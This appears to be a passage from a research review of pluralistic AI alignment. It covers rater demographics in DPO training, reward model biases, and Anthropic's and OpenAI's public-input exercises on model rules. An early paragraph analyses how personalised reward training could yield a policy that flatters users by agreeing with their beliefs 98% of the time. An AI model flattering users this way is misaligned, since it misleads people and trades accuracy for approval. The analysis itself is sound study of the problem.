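However, the participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the system's suggestions changed what they cared about, a model given those suggestions would have an advantage. Blair and colleagues regard forming a preference through reflection as a benefit, since people often have no settled view of an unfamiliar situation. But the method can therefore influence the preferences it is supposed to measure.

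Training on personal rewards may also produce a policy that flatters users by endorsing whatever they already believe. Suppose half of users hold a belief, half reject it, and each user prefers the answer that agrees with them in 60% of comparisons. If prompts don't reveal the user's view, the pooled votes split 50/50 and both answers get the same reward. A personal reward model that has learned each user's view instead fits the 60/40 split and gives agreement a higher reward. With the usual strong optimisation (τ = 0.1), the policy then agrees with each user 98% of the time.

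Halpern and colleagues raise a similar concern about echo chambers, but argue that a small set of reward functions limits how closely a system can tailor itself to one person. This helps with unusual beliefs, but a user with a common belief could still always receive the function that agrees with it. A developer could also personalise style while holding everyone to the same standard of accuracy. That would suit PRISM's participants, who rated factual accuracy as far more important than having a model reflect their values. LoRe's formula would allow this if accuracy had its own basis function with the same weight for every user. The developer would have to train that function separately, on labels for whether answers are true, because votes alone don't determine what each basis function means.

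## Training runs and deployed systems: whose preferences reach the user

A chatbot's default behaviour, before it knows anything about its user, depends on who rated the training examples, how the developer combined their ratings, and who wrote the rules that the raters or an AI judge followed.

### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied both the raters and the way of combining their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each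 answer, and 85% of the time they didn't all give the same rating, counting differences of a single point on a five-point scale.

Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives found them more so than liberals did. The paper describes the first two gaps as 18% and 44%, but these are differences in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, a similar man would have a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a White participant would correspond to 59% for a similar Black participant.

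The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points.

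The choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, though not by much in this experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether any group preferred the model trained on its ratings, because the participants never rated the trained models. Instead, GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with 85% of its scores, but AI judges' default ratings tend to be closest to those of White and college-educated people. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could therefore have become more emotionally aware by their standards and still have scored lower.

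Each of these models also pools the people within a group, who disagreed a lot with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups.

### Averages worked better than majorities

The method of combining ratings made a bigger difference than the raters' gender. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

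| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Keep every rating, reduced to three levels | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating, reduced to two levels | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves only one label per answer, did about as well as keeping them all, so the result is better evidence against majority voting than against pooling in general. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke these ties at random. This may be why majority voting did hardly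 better than using one person's rating. An average keeps some information about how strongly the dissenters felt.

A shortage of training data is a simpler explanation for the poor result with unanimous ratings. If people disagreed about 85% of the answers, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left to train on. The two-level scale also lost data, because the researchers dropped neutral ratings to create it.

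The researchers also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction about a third smaller.

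All of these comparisons define success as lower toxicity, as measured by GPT-4o-mini. They show which method lowers that measure the most, but not which method best represents the raters.

### Whose opinions existing reward models favour

A developer who downloads a ready-made reward model usually knows little about the people whose preferences shaped its scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, using the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

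The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views badly. The ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

This is surprising, since AI judges tend to be closest to college-educated people. One possible explanation is that a model with weak preferences gets higher percentages for divided groups. Suppose a reward model scores two answers equally, which Elle's method converts to 50/50. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, its alignment is 0.95 with a group that split 55/45 and 0.60 with a group that split 90/10. The model appears closer to the divided group even though it scored both answers the same. Groups with extreme views probably answer political questions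 more uniformly than others, so if every model's scores were nearly equal, these groups would rank near the bottom for all of them. Running the same test on an imaginary model that scores all answers equally would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

On PRISM, reward models' overall match with participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and the match varied more between models than between demographic groups. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group rarely improved its match with that group and usually worsened it.

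Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One of the seven models never gave its highest score to this kind of answer on any question, while another nearly always did. Preferring the stereotype here is an error rather than an unusual taste. Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models could behave differently.

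### Human and AI feedback: only averages

None of these experiments compares a model trained on human feedback with one trained on an AI judge's feedback. The most direct comparison is still the 2023 test by Lee and colleagues. Like the Constitutional AI experiment, it reports averages across evaluators, with no separate results for different groups of users.

Detecting a difference between groups takes a larger study than measuring an average. If 55% of one group and 45% of another preferred the human-trained model, researchers would need about 390 independent comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. They would also have to recruit evaluators by group, as Ali and colleagues did with raters.

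So nobody has shown that switching from human to AI feedback leaves particular groups worse off, and nobody has shown that it doesn't.

### Anthropic's constitution and the public's

Constitutional AI's judge followed principles that a small research team had chosen. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead. They wrote that the field had no well-defined process for collecting public views and using them in training.

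Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants used Polis, an online platform for gathering the views of large groups, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. The organisers turned the results into 75 principles and compared them with 58 of Anthropic's existing ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). They then trained a model on the public's principles.

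About half of the content in the public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped, according to *What if normal people define the rules for AI*, a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The public's principles put more emphasis on what a chatbot should do, and Anthropic's on what it should avoid. The model trained on the public's principles showed less of certain social biases, but the two models were politically similar.

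The organisers left out some statements because participants disagreed on them, and others because the organisers themselves considered them problematic. This is a sensible way to write a usable list of rules, but it means the model learned mostly from principles that people shared. The exercise changed who wrote the standard but still produced only one, which gave the model no way to serve people who wanted different things.

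### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stresses customisation and intellectual freedom, within limits meant to prevent real harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

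In August 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the ideal answer was debatable. An AI judge called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). On average, participants agreed with the judge about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

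An average agreement of 80% can hide a group that the Spec serves badly. For example, the average would be 80% if three quarters of participants agreed with the judge 90% of the time and the rest agreed only half the time. OpenAI broke the figure down by section of the Spec, which shows which topics were contentious but not who disagreed. The figure also depends on the judge. OpenAI acknowledges that another model could interpret the same Spec differently, and that its judge had previously been trained on human preference data.

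The researchers used two methods to find changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In the first, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the judge's rankings match the participants' more often. This method is close to majority rule. If people split 60/40 on a question and the Spec sides with the 40%, reversing the Spec's position raises agreement from 40% to 60%, and no single rule can do better. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, which a model checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide, but this method can't handle as many responses.

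OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and accepted, postponed or rejected them. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It didn't adopt two changes that participants had supported, which would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI said this was partly because participants had judged each example alone, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for instance, or considering whether tailored political messages could enable mass manipulation.

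Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision, saying the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The new policy matched what participants had wanted, but OpenAI had made both the earlier decision and this one itself.

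OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It suggested that later work might define several defaults reflecting different values.

### Keeping the disagreements, then averaging them

In January 2026, OpenAI released more of the survey data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes criteria that participants rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) for each prompt, including some they had written themselves. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, and some contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to stick to those advantages and another was to assess the effects on gender equality.

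A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. For the Senegal question, it keeps the one about gender equality and drops the one about sticking to the question. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four retained criteria is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. For a parent whose religion teaches otherwise, this is close to the opposite of the request. It is also hard to reconcile with another retained criterion, which tells the model to avoid personal opinions. (OpenAI notes that the criteria reflect participants' views and not its own.)

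The full version keeps these conflicts in the data, but the method for scoring a chatbot's answer removes most of them. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people all give it +5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If eight give it +10 and eight give it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if all 16 were indifferent.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, the two versions predicted preferences about equally well. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one for each prompt, the scores matched its order for about 75% of pairs. One would expect a score built on averages to predict the group's preferences better than an individual's. OpenAI released the full ratings, so anyone can still model the disagreements.

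### What makes a single standard legitimate

A developer doesn't need everyone's agreement to set a standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the standard's legitimacy depends on what the raters are meant to do. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority as members of the public, in which case their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

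Human raters don't always represent the public. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they generally rejected prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Even a careful person who disagreed on 30% of examples would generally have been rejected. Replacing such raters with an AI judge takes little influence away from the public, because the raters' job was to reproduce the researchers' preferences.

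The right checks also depend on the raters' role. Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality if they are extending the designers' judgment or identifying facts, but a poor one if they are supposed to represent a population that disagrees. Coyne considers it incoherent to give raters authority and then remove those who disagree with the designers. A company that claims public backing while making the decisions itself can also appear to shift responsibility for harm onto people who had no real control.

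Coyne therefore recommends separate instructions, raters and checks for different qualities, instead of one overall preference label. Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

When a chatbot makes a factual error, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, raters are useful as evidence about the right answer. Those who vote for the wrong dose have no claim to representation, so a single standard is legitimate. An AI judge can apply that standard if it is more accurate than the best panel of raters the developer could afford. A judge that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of five raters who are each right 70% of the time, but less accurate than their majority vote if their errors are independent. Testing the judge requires verified answers, because scoring it on agreement with the raters would also reward it for copying their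 mistakes.

Coyne uses the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to discuss it. Reasonable people differ on this refusal policy, even though there is a correct answer about who won. Coyne would let the public decide the policy, which requires a random or representative group and a developer that has agreed in advance to follow the group's decision.

Neither company's exercise meets both conditions. Anthropic's participants roughly represented American adults, but the organisers could leave out statements they found problematic. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the company kept the final decision. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used participants' views as evidence of public opinion and then applied its own judgment. This is defensible because the company knows about risks that participants didn't consider and remains answerable for any harm.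 But the case for the resulting policy then rests on the company's reasons and accountability, with only limited support from the survey.

Suppose a developer did let the public decide ten policies by majority vote, and each vote split 80% to 20%. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others. If a random fifth dissented each time, the average person would get their way on eight policies, but if the same fifth always dissented, those people would never get their way. The pooled results are identical in both cases, so judging whether majority rule is fair here requires knowing how each person voted across policies.

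An AI judge can apply the chosen policy consistently, which matters when answering one user's request could harm other people. But under Coyne's account, the judge has no authority of its own. Where the policy is vague, the judge's interpretation becomes part of it, so whoever has authority over the policy needs to review those cases.

Coyne treats literary style largely as the company's decision, because there is no correct answer and the company has a stake in how its product sounds. A developer may therefore prefer short sentences, as a magazine might, and use an AI judge to enforce that preference. This is a good argument for setting a default, but it is much weaker when a user asks for long sentences, since giving that user what they want doesn't affect other users.

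A developer's right to choose a house style doesn't make a judge's verdict evidence of quality. In the short-story experiment, the judge strongly favoured DeepSeek-R1's stories, but the readers didn't. A developer could legitimately train a chatbot to write more like R1, but would need evidence from readers to advertise the result as better fiction.
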